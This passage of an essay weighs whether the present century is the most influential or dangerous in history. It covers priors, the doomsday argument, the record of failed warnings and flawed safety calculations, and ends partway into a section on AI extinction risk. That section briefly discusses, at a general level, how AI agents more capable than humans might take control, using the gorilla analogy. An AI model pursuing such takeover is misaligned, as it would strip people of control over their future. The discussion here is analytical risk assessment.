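In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the argument starts from the wrong claim. He points out that MacAskill's wording includes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future, so anyone who knew the claim to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that humanity's survival is especially uncertain now.

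Mogensen's repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. This allows for a real chance of early extinction, but it also changes the prior. Let N be the number of people living now or later, in millions. If someone knew N, self-sampling would give a probability of 1/N of being among the million most influential of them. Since nobody knows N, the prior is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities:

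E(1/N) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n)

It is tempting to use 1/E(N) instead, which means averaging the population first and then dividing. The two can be wildly different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

or about 1 in 77,000. If a trillion trillion people follow in the other 90% of cases, 1/E(N) is only about one in a million trillion. The correct prior is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Compared with the 1 in 100 million that MacAskill derives from 100 trillion people, the gain is smaller, a factor of about 1,300.

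MacAskill made this mistake in the first version of his 2019 post. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting another trillion years, which makes its expected future at least a million centuries long, and concluded that the prior for the present century was 1 in a million. But if humanity lasted another 1,000 centuries in all the other cases, the average of 1/N would be about 1 in 1,000. He corrected the passage in March 2020 and changed the claim he was arguing against to the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead.

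The restated claim largely avoids Mogensen's objection. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which no one is born after us, where the million most influential people are a million of those now alive. The prior probability of shaping the lives of a trillion trillion successors stays as small as before. Mogensen's correction therefore helps someone who says that humanity may be about to die out, but it helps much less if they add that a vast and safe future is likely once people get through this century.

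Assuming that every century is equally dangerous also has awkward consequences. If humanity had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, the risk of extinction per century would then be about 1 in 1.1 billion. Few people would accept such a low figure on the strength of a prior. Someone could start instead from the present risk, which is easier to study than the next trillion years. If that risk were 1 in 1,000 in every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 centuries, and its chance of reaching a trillion years would be practically zero. So if the present risk is appreciable and humanity still has a very long future, most later centuries must be far safer than this one.

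### Comparing the present only with the past

Calling a risk unprecedented compares it only with the past, so the prior doesn't depend on how many people are still to come. Mogensen briefly considers this version, noting that at least 100 billion people have existed, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. He sets the figure aside because MacAskill wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or later, which depends on how influential future people will be, and because MacAskill already believes that the present is more influential than any earlier time.

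To judge whether a danger is unprecedented, we need to compare the present only with the past, and the result depends on whether we count years or people. The writer Freddie deBoer counts years to defend his "temporal Copernican principle", the view that people should not expect an apocalypse or any other extraordinary event in their own lifetimes. In his example, if the human species lasts 300,000 years and the historian Yuval Harari lives to 100, Harari's life will cover 0.033% of human existence (deBoer wrote 0.33%). DeBoer asks how likely it is that the most important period falls within so small a share. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer lists among those who ignore the principle, rejected the charge in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* in September 2024. Alexander pointed out the misplaced decimal, but his main objection was a different one.

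Counting years gives a century when few people lived the same weight as one when billions did. The 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are about 7.7% of the 100 billion who have ever existed. If one divided all 100 billion, in order of birth, into 13 equal groups, people now alive would make up the last group, and the chance that this group faced the greatest danger would be 1 in 13.

The table compares these priors and shows how Bayes factors of 10 and 100 would change each one. The factor of 100 is the cap from MacAskill's post. The factor of 10 corresponds to a false alarm in one century out of ten.

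| Claim | Prior | After a factor of 10 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential, with 100 trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Among the million most influential of the 100 billion so far | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| The most dangerous of 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| The most dangerous of the last 100 centuries | 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% |
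| The most endangered of 13 equal groups of people | 1 in 13 | 45% | 89% |

The same evidence can thus leave the hinge of history claim at one in a million and make the claim about the last 100 centuries as likely as not. The probability in the second row is so low mainly because a million people are a tiny part of a generation. Even if the million most influential people in history were all alive today, a randomly chosen living person would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being one of them.

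Which count is better depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to strike in an empty century as in a crowded one, so years are the better unit for natural hazards. More people can produce more dangerous inventions, which favours counting people for anthropogenic risk. Someone who claims that the total risk is unprecedented should probably report both results. The choice of unit shifts the prior from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 13, a factor of about 150, so reporting only one may hide most of the disagreement.

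### Whether later people will know more

MacAskill has a second argument against the claim that we live at the hinge of history, and it does not depend on priors. He believes that the influence of comparable people has grown over time, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so people in the future will probably be more influential than people today.

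MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. He had no idea that an asteroid or a supervolcano might end humanity, and he could have done nothing about either. He probably regarded slavery as natural and women as of lesser moral standing, so his altruistic priorities would look badly wrong today. MacAskill sees a similar but weaker contrast with 1970, when scientists had not yet proposed nuclear winter and philosophers had hardly begun to study the ethics of creating future people.

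Present knowledge also has large gaps. Nobody knows how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, and forecasting more than a few years ahead is still poorly understood. If future people fill these gaps, they will make better use of the same resources. MacAskill accepts that learning must eventually slow, and that waiting for ever would leave less and less of the future to influence.

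Mogensen doubts that the first premise describes a trend. MacAskill mostly compares the present with earlier dates, and gives little evidence that people in, say, 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. One large rise at the end of a flat record would fit his examples equally well, and would make the present look more special. The premise is also surprising, because earlier people can affect everything that later people affect, as well as what happens in between.

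The argument also leaves it unclear whose beliefs determine a past person's influence. MacAskill defines influence by our own probabilities, but the European of 1600 is rated as having little influence because of what he didn't know. Mogensen describes a possible fix, which is to imagine that past people had tried to do the most good according to their own beliefs, and then judge the expected results by ours. He sees a deeper problem in the distinction between spending resources directly and investing them for later. MacAskill counts winning more people over to impartial altruism as investment, but he seems to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending. And if the value of investing has risen as fast as the value of spending, the upward trend gives no reason to wait.

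Neither position in this dispute settles how dangerous the present is. The asteroid risk in 1600 was about the same as it is now, but people can now detect asteroids and might deflect one, which raises their influence while lowering the risk. MacAskill's view that the present is more influential than any earlier time therefore does not directly support the claim that it is more dangerous.

MacAskill's later work puts more weight on the near future. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect this to force a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse, and they want people to prepare now because later AI systems could not do all of the preparation. Even if the present is not the most influential time ever, their argument weakens the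 case for leaving matters to wiser successors, since some of those decisions might come before the successors do.

### A prior for events that can happen only once

Ord rejects the uniform prior. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argues that a decisive event is more likely to fall in an early century than a late one, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once. Even if the chance is the same in every century that humanity reaches, a later century is less likely to contain the first such event, because it may already have happened.

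The chance per century is unknown, so Ord estimates it from the number of centuries, n, that have passed without a decisive event. Laplace's rule gives 1/(n + 2) for the next century. Ord prefers a starting point known as the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 100%, and which leads to

1 / (2n + 2)

After 2,000 uneventful centuries, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of a decisive event in the coming century, and Ord's rule gives 1 in 4,002. Ord prefers to measure history in lives rather than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history. This raises the chance to about 5% on Laplace's rule and 2.5% on his own.

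MacAskill answers that Ord has changed the question. Ord estimates whether a decisive event will happen, while MacAskill asks who is the most influential. For a superlative like that, Laplace's rule gives strange results. The first person ever to live would have to see a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if billions of people were certain to follow. With exactly three people, the rule gives

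1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

as the total probability that one of them is the most influential, although one of them has to be. The answer also depends on the starting date, which might be the origin of *Homo sapiens*, the first cities or the first computer.

Ord accepts that the rule doesn't suit arbitrary superlatives, but he would use it where the total population is radically uncertain or where an early event prevents later ones. His main, more modest claim is that any reasonable prior should decline over time, and that MacAskill's conclusion fails if it declines fast enough. He also objects that the uniform prior leaves almost no chance of extinction in the next century, even after people have looked at the evidence.

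Ord admits that his own prior has an embarrassing implication. On Laplace's rule, the chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event was only 1 in 2,001. This matters to anyone who is unsure which prior to use. Suppose someone gives Ord's 5% a weight of 10% and a nearly zero prior the other 90%. The mixture seems to give 0.5%. But if we count in lives, the chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now was only about 1 in 20 under Ord's prior, and close to 1 under the other. Adjusting for this lowers the mixture to roughly 1 in 3,500, which is still tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million.

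In his later paper, MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than include them in the prior. He notes that how many people come after someone makes little difference by itself, because the first person ever to live has only twice as many successors as the median person.

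Past events don't clearly favour either side. According to one comment on the 2019 post, a uniform prior would have made humans very unlikely to reach the Moon so early in a long history. According to a reply, priors like Ord's would have made them unlikely to take so long.

### How heavy the burden of proof is

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century. The sceptic's prior is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 if humanity's future is about as long as its past, and less than 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Karnofsky accepts that a surprising claim needs strong evidence, but he thinks most of the surprise disappears before considering the technology.

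He then narrows the range of candidates. He thinks it reasonable to expect that if humanity ever launches a stable civilisation across the galaxy, it will do so within the next 1,000 centuries. The century of the launch would be a natural choice for the most important one, so each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. MacAskill's paper allows a similar calculation. He grants that someone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its being in the surrounding 10,000 years. Spread evenly, 10% is also 1 in 1,000 per century.

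Karnofsky acknowledges that a gap remains and puts it at a factor of about 100. More exactly, raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to his 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 180, and raising it to 30% takes about 430. Both factors are demanding and exceed the cap of 100 for a general impression of living at a pivotal time, but they are tens of thousands of times smaller than 11 million.

The burden shrinks much further if the question is about an event instead of a superlative. Karnofsky cites a report by his organisation, Open Philanthropy, that estimates when artificial general intelligence might arrive while using as little knowledge of AI as possible. It relies on how long people have tried, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. Its best guess was 20% by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. Karnofsky's own figure for a comparable form of AI by then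 was about two in three, which requires a Bayes factor of only

(2/1) ÷ (1/4) = 8

To get from there to the most important century, he multiplies by the probability that humans soon stop being the main force in the world and the probability that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. He puts each at 50% or more, so the product is at least 1 in 6. Splitting the claim into steps means it no longer needs one overwhelming piece of evidence, but each of the two later steps needs its own argument, because the 20% prior can't be used for either.

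### The surprise of being early

Karnofsky's other reply is that anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years must already believe that people today are among the very first, which is itself extraordinary. If a trillion trillion people ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion.

The claim that we live at the hinge of history may seem suspicious mostly because it places us early in history. Early humans could plausibly matter a great deal, since they were few, they lived on one planet, and their extinction would have prevented everything later. If the first 100 billion people are divided into 13 groups of 7.7 billion, living in the most influential group is only 13 times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion at all. Someone who readily accepts that we are early but dismisses the claim that we are in the most influential group is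 applying two standards.

MacAskill agrees that living in a small civilisation on a single planet is a strong reason to raise the probability that our time is special, but he warns against raising it too far. Humanity may stay close to Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. One group could still influence the rest long after people began to settle the solar system, because light crosses the asteroid belt's diameter in about an hour. The argument from earliness therefore applies to the next several thousand years, not to this century in particular.

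Another response is to doubt that people today are early. MacAskill's 2019 post discusses the possibility that they are living in a computer simulation of a famous period. He is reluctant to give this much weight because a more ordinary explanation is that the arguments for the hinge of history are weak. People today would also not be early if few people came after them.

### The doomsday argument

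The second possibility leads to the doomsday argument, in which the same assumption of typicality implies that humanity will probably end sooner than otherwise expected. Suppose someone knows that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and thinks the total who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under self-sampling, the chance of having any particular place in the order of birth is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. A place near number 100 billion is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is small. The odds shift from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small total, a probability of 99.9%.

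The usual reply is the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as evidence that many people exist. Before considering their place in the order, people should favour each hypothesis in proportion to its population. The larger total therefore starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, which cancel the odds of 1,000 to 1 against it from their place in the order, so the probability returns to 50%.

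This principle returns people to the beliefs they held before they considered their birth order, which many find reassuring. But if two theories of the universe fit the observations equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, the principle favours that theory by a factor of a trillion before anyone has run an experiment. Simpson (2016) raises another objection in *Apocalypse Now?*, arguing that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all conclude that they live unusually early in the history of their species, and most of them would have to be wrong.

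Simpson offers a version of the doomsday argument meant to withstand the reply. He imagines each civilisation as an urn, with its members as balls numbered in order of birth. Someone empties all the urns into one large urn and draws a single ball. A low number suggests that the typical urn was small, because large urns would have added many high numbers to the mixture. A preference for more observers in total makes no difference, since a larger total could come from more urns of the same size. If the populations of civilisations follow a power law, the probability that humanity's total will exceed k times the number born so far is 1/k, so there is an even chance that future births will not outnumber past ones. Simpson translates this into a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or 18% a century.

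That figure is close to Ord's total of 1 in 6, but it uses no information about weapons, diseases or machines. It depends on treating oneself as a random draw from the members of all civilisations, and on a guess about their size, though we know of only one.

MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and thinks it defeats the doomsday argument. He says his own argument still holds because it concerns who is influential within a population of a given size, and favouring larger populations doesn't affect that question. Someone can therefore reject the prediction that humanity will end early and still start with a very low prior that we live at the hinge of history.

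The doomsday argument does not show that the present danger is unprecedented. In Simpson's version, the risk over any period grows with the number of births in that period relative to all births before it. A crowded century would then be more dangerous than most earlier ones, even if nobody had invented anything. But the first centuries would be more dangerous still, because each added a large share of everyone born up to that time. A person born when a billion people had ever lived could have used the same formula to give even odds that at most another billion would follow, but about 99 billion have followed so far.

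## Comparing the claim with earlier warnings

More than 2,200 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once. "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages," he said, in a speech that MacAskill quotes. He warned that if the king delayed, the other lords would form an alliance against Qin, and after that nobody could ever annex their lands. Li Si's phrase closely resembles "a one-in-ten-thousand-year challenge", although in classical Chinese "ten thousand" often just means a very large number.

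Li Si was right about the opportunity. Qin completed its conquest in 221 BC, its king became the First Emperor, and China had emperors for most of the next 2,100 years. But he was wrong to think that such a chance would come only once. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about 15 years, and by 202 BC the founder of the Han dynasty had reunited China. Later dynasties reunited it again after much longer divisions. A delay might still have ended Qin's own ambitions, but the king took Li Si's advice, so we can't know. The Han also inherited much of what Qin had built, which may have made their task easier. Li Si overstated how unusual his time was, but a courtier who dismissed him for that reason would have misjudged how important the moment was.

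### Warnings that can be checked

Earlier claims that the present is unique form a reference class, and their record should affect how much we trust the next such claim. To judge that record, we need warnings specific enough to check, including the ones that came true.

The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, gave a good example of an earlier warning in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said of nuclear weapons. He meant explosions through "accident, or folly, or madness", which excludes tests. No such nuclear explosion had happened by the end of 1970. The conventional explosives in some American nuclear bombs did go off in air crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium.

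However, Snow's forecast was conditional. He expected the explosions if the arms race accelerated, other countries joined it and there was no agreement on nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. The arms race went on, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Snow's conditions were only partly met, so the outcome does not clearly refute him.

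His confidence was unjustified in any case. He argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would eventually blow up. That may be true, but it doesn't establish when. Even a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years would require a yearly probability of about 26%, and he offered no evidence for a rate that high. He also predicted that, under the same conditions, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years. He was right about China, but no other country carried out its first test in that time.

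Snow had issued other warnings in a lecture the year before. According to *The Rede Lecture and After*, he said that the gap between the West and Asia or Africa could not last more than fifty years. By 2009 it had narrowed greatly in East Asia but was still wide in most of Africa. He also feared that Western countries would decline steeply if they did not reform their education. The New Atlantis' *Fifty Years of “Two Cultures”* (2009) judges that he was mistaken, because the West won the Cold War even though Britain and America never gave science education the priority that the Soviets did. This forecast failed more clearly than the one about bombs, since people largely ignored his advice and the decline did not follow.

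Other warnings proved correct. The Spectator recalled in 1954 that, after Hiroshima, atomic scientists had assumed that both halves of the world would have large numbers of atomic bombs within fifteen years, perhaps less. By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand.

These examples are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often such warnings are right. A fair comparison would also need to include reassuring forecasts, such as Buckle's claim that war was steadily declining.

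### Why people may overrate their own time

MacAskill suggests that salience is one of two biases that could produce false claims of a unique moment. People easily see the importance of present events, but they take the results of past events for granted, and future events involve unknown technologies. He offers Li Si as an example, but Li Si was trying to persuade a king, so he also had a reason to exaggerate.

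MacAskill calls the other confirmation bias, though much of what he describes is closer to motivated reasoning. People who want more action against extinction, and he includes himself, would like others to think the risk is high, so they may overstate it without noticing. The same problem affects people who want to be reassured. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe in *Probing the Improbable* that modellers who want a particular result can bias a risk model towards safety if they support a project and towards danger if they oppose it.

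In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" for the belief that one's own times are more important than any other. The term itself is not evidence of how common that belief is. In *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, the economist Marc Bellemare (2013) thought that psychologists had since provided strong evidence of the tendency through new experiments on how people see their own lives.

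In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first experiment, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality test. The researchers then asked some of them, chosen at random, to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest to answer as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared the changes people of each age predicted with the changes people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both covered the decade between those ages.

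At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Further experiments found the same pattern for values (2,717 people) and for preferences such as favourite foods and best friends (7,130 people). Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people see the present as the point at which they have become who they will remain.

Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one check against such data, using an American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 other adults twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. In their own sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. The memories therefore matched actual change better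 than the predictions did, although the two groups had taken different tests.

Another objection is statistical. Suppose a woman scores 50 for extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to score 40 or 60 in ten years. Her best single guess is 50, which looks like a prediction of no change, even though she expects to change by 10 points. This cannot explain the whole result, because the gap remained when the researchers asked another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed or would change as a person.

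A later study, Harris and Busseri's *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* (2019), used three waves of the American survey, in which the same 2,390 adults rated their lives about every nine years. Average satisfaction hardly changed, but younger adults had expected it to rise and older ones had expected it to fall. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues (2020) replied that averages hide individual changes. If one person's score rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same. The study's figures for individuals partly support this reply, since 36% expected too little change and 26% too much.

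Even if the illusion is real, it is weak evidence about how people judge history. *Forever young* (2024) found it in children aged 4 to 11 when they thought about themselves, but not when they thought about other people. Haas and Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a larger effect among Americans than among Japanese, so it may not be a fixed feature of human thought. If people thought about society as these participants thought about themselves, they would expect the future to resemble the present, so the illusion seems more likely to make them doubt a warning of upheaval than believe it.

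Such biases make false alarms more common, which lowers the Bayes factor of any new alarm. None of these studies measures by how much.

### What a run of failed warnings shows

A list of past warnings of human extinction can contain only failed ones, because a correct warning would have left nobody to add it to the list. Survivorship raised a similar problem for the geological record. The 100% failure rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the present warning. But the number of warnings that humanity has survived can be evidence, at least for those who accept Thomas's view that people may count their own survival.

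How much a failed warning counts against later ones depends on the probability attached to it. Suppose several people each warned of a 10% chance that some new danger would kill everyone. For simplicity, assume the warnings were either all sound, so the true chance was 10% each time, or all empty, so it was zero. A reader starts by thinking these equally likely. The probability of surviving each danger is 90% if the warnings are sound and 100% if they are empty, so each survival multiplies the odds that they are sound by 0.9. The table shows how the reader's trust in the warnings falls, with similar calculations for warnings of 1% and 50%.

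| Failed warnings | Trust if each gave a 1% chance | Trust if each gave 10% | Trust if each gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| 20 | 45% | 11% | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 38% | 0.5% | Practically zero |

A single failed prediction refutes someone who claimed certainty, as Snow did, provided its conditions were met, but it is only weak evidence against someone who gave a 10% chance. After twenty failures, the reader has good reason to doubt the next 10% warning, but should still put the chance of extinction at about 1.1%, or 1 in 92. We can infer with modest confidence from how long humans have survived that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870 per century. If the warning covers a century, 1 in 92 is more than nine times that limit.

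A warning may also fail because people acted on it. If acting on sound warnings had halved the danger each time, from 10% to 5%, trust after twenty failures would be 26% instead of 11%. Because believers can always claim that a warning worked, they need to show what people did differently and why that would have reduced the danger. The 1963 treaty was a real change, but it restricted tests, and it is unclear how much it reduced the chance of a bomb going off by accident.

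The table also assumes that earlier failures count fully against the next warning, although one person may fear comets and another a laboratory accident. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the record of the earlier twenty warnings applies to the next one, and that the reader would otherwise give it a 50% chance of being right. Trust then falls only to about 30%. Failures should count most against a new warning based on similar reasoning about a similar danger.

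A specific reason to expect a disaster can outweigh a long record of safety. The American space shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when engineers warned in January 1986 that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA launched *Challenger* the next day, and all seven people on board died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials. But they knew what the seals were made of and how the seals had behaved on earlier flights, which was better evidence about that launch than the 24 safe returns.

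### Dangers that scientists checked by calculation

Scientists have sometimes faced a danger with no past cases to study. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility Edward Teller had raised in 1942. The heat might force nitrogen nuclei in the air to fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse until the reaction spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere.

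This looks like a model of how to examine a new danger, because the physicists had a definite mechanism and could compare two rates. But their conclusion was only as reliable as the calculation. Ord and colleagues give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how dangerous the project would be in that case.

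Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The result is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's estimate even smaller would hardly change the total, but a second check of the argument might.

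A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors don't always lead to retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

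An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

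The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the Trinity bomb, had expected 4 to 8. They understood the physics involved, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers made this error even though they were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake. So the success of the Trinity calculation does not show that such calculations can be trusted to one part in a million.

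Particle colliders raised the same problem. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be

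1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

This is 1.5 million times the estimated risk. They regard Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivorship as a flaw that experts had missed while the machine ran for five years. If Thomas is right, it was not a flaw, but either way someone made a mistake, in the original argument or in the correction.

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, prompted fears that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the analysis was flawed, the total probability could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 10^−36, which nobody could know.

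The analysis was better than this number suggests because it combined three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Even if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

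If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an assumption common to all three is wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least that high.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every act that can't be proven safe beyond all doubt, such as dropping a pencil. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million was right, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

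The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument leaves readers with whatever estimate they had reason to hold without it. For a collider, that estimate could be very low, so the formula alone does not show that the machine was too dangerous to run.

### The same doubt about arguments for danger

Ord and colleagues note that the formula works in the other direction for extremely high estimates. Suppose someone argues in ten steps that a catastrophe is 99% likely, and each step has a 90% chance of being sound if the earlier ones are. The whole argument then has only a 35% chance of being sound. If the risk would otherwise be 1%, the formula gives

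(0.99 × 0.35) + (0.01 × 0.65) ≈ 35%

That is still a very high risk, but far from the near-certainty the argument seemed to establish. Certainty is even harder to defend, because every step would have to be beyond doubt.

However, a small chance of a flaw in the argument can affect low estimates far more than high ones. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can multiply an estimate of one in a billion by a thousand, but it would barely change an estimate of 10%. Even if an argument for a 10% risk is as likely to be flawed as sound, the risk is still at least 5%. To lower the 10% to 1 in 10,000, a reader would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the argument was flawed. In the earlier example, twenty failed warnings justified only 89% confidence.

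## Testing the claim for artificial intelligence

Humanity's record of survival implies, with modest confidence, that the average natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870 a century, or about 0.11%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is similar, at 1 in 1,000. An extinction risk from AI above roughly 0.1% a century would therefore probably be greater than any before it, though humanity could have survived a few much riskier centuries in the distant past. Public argument is mostly about whether the risk is 1%, 10% or more, which matters a great deal for what people should do, but a much smaller risk could still be unprecedented.

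Whether the danger is new in kind is a separate question. The argument that it is rests on three possibilities: AI systems may become agents more capable than humans, they may speed up the research that improves them, and they may spread faster than institutions can adapt.

### The nearest precedents

The nearest precedent for agents more capable than humans is the arrival of humans among other animals. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom's remark that people now have more influence over the fate of gorillas than gorillas do. But people design and train AI, whereas gorillas didn't build humans or have any say in what humans would want. The comparison also assumes that intelligence brings power. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to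 mice.

Companies and governments are another candidate, since they combine many minds and can do things no individual can. But they consist of people, who can resign or refuse orders and would die in any catastrophe that killed everyone. An artificial agent need not depend on people in this way.

AI that speeds up AI research also has a partial precedent, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. In those cases people still did part of the work, which limited the pace. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at the old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

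1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even infinitely fast AI could raise this speedup only to fivefold. If AI did all the work, research would go ten times faster, and each improvement in AI could raise the speed again. The precedent therefore stops applying only if people no longer limit the pace of research. Even then, slow experiments or a shortage of computer chips could hold research back.

The spread of AI has the strongest precedents. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss several in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electric generators hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and organisation first. Generative AI seems to be spreading faster. About 40% of American adults were using it within two years of the first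 mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But most used it rarely, and in August 2024 it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is now two years old, so it is weak evidence of how much people use AI today.

People who want to do harm don't have to wait for offices and factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The closest precedent they give is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They call the advantage that worms gave attackers unprecedented, and recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually adapted by fixing software faster and paying people to report its flaws. The precedent is reassuring about computer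 attacks, but much less so about extinction, because worms could not have killed everyone.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, collects historical cases to show that the failures people fear from superintelligence resemble ones that have already caused serious harm. These cases make the danger more credible, but they also make it look less new. Someone who relies on them can still argue that the risk is greater than any before it, but will find it harder to argue that it is a new kind of risk.

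### How the answer depends on the reference class

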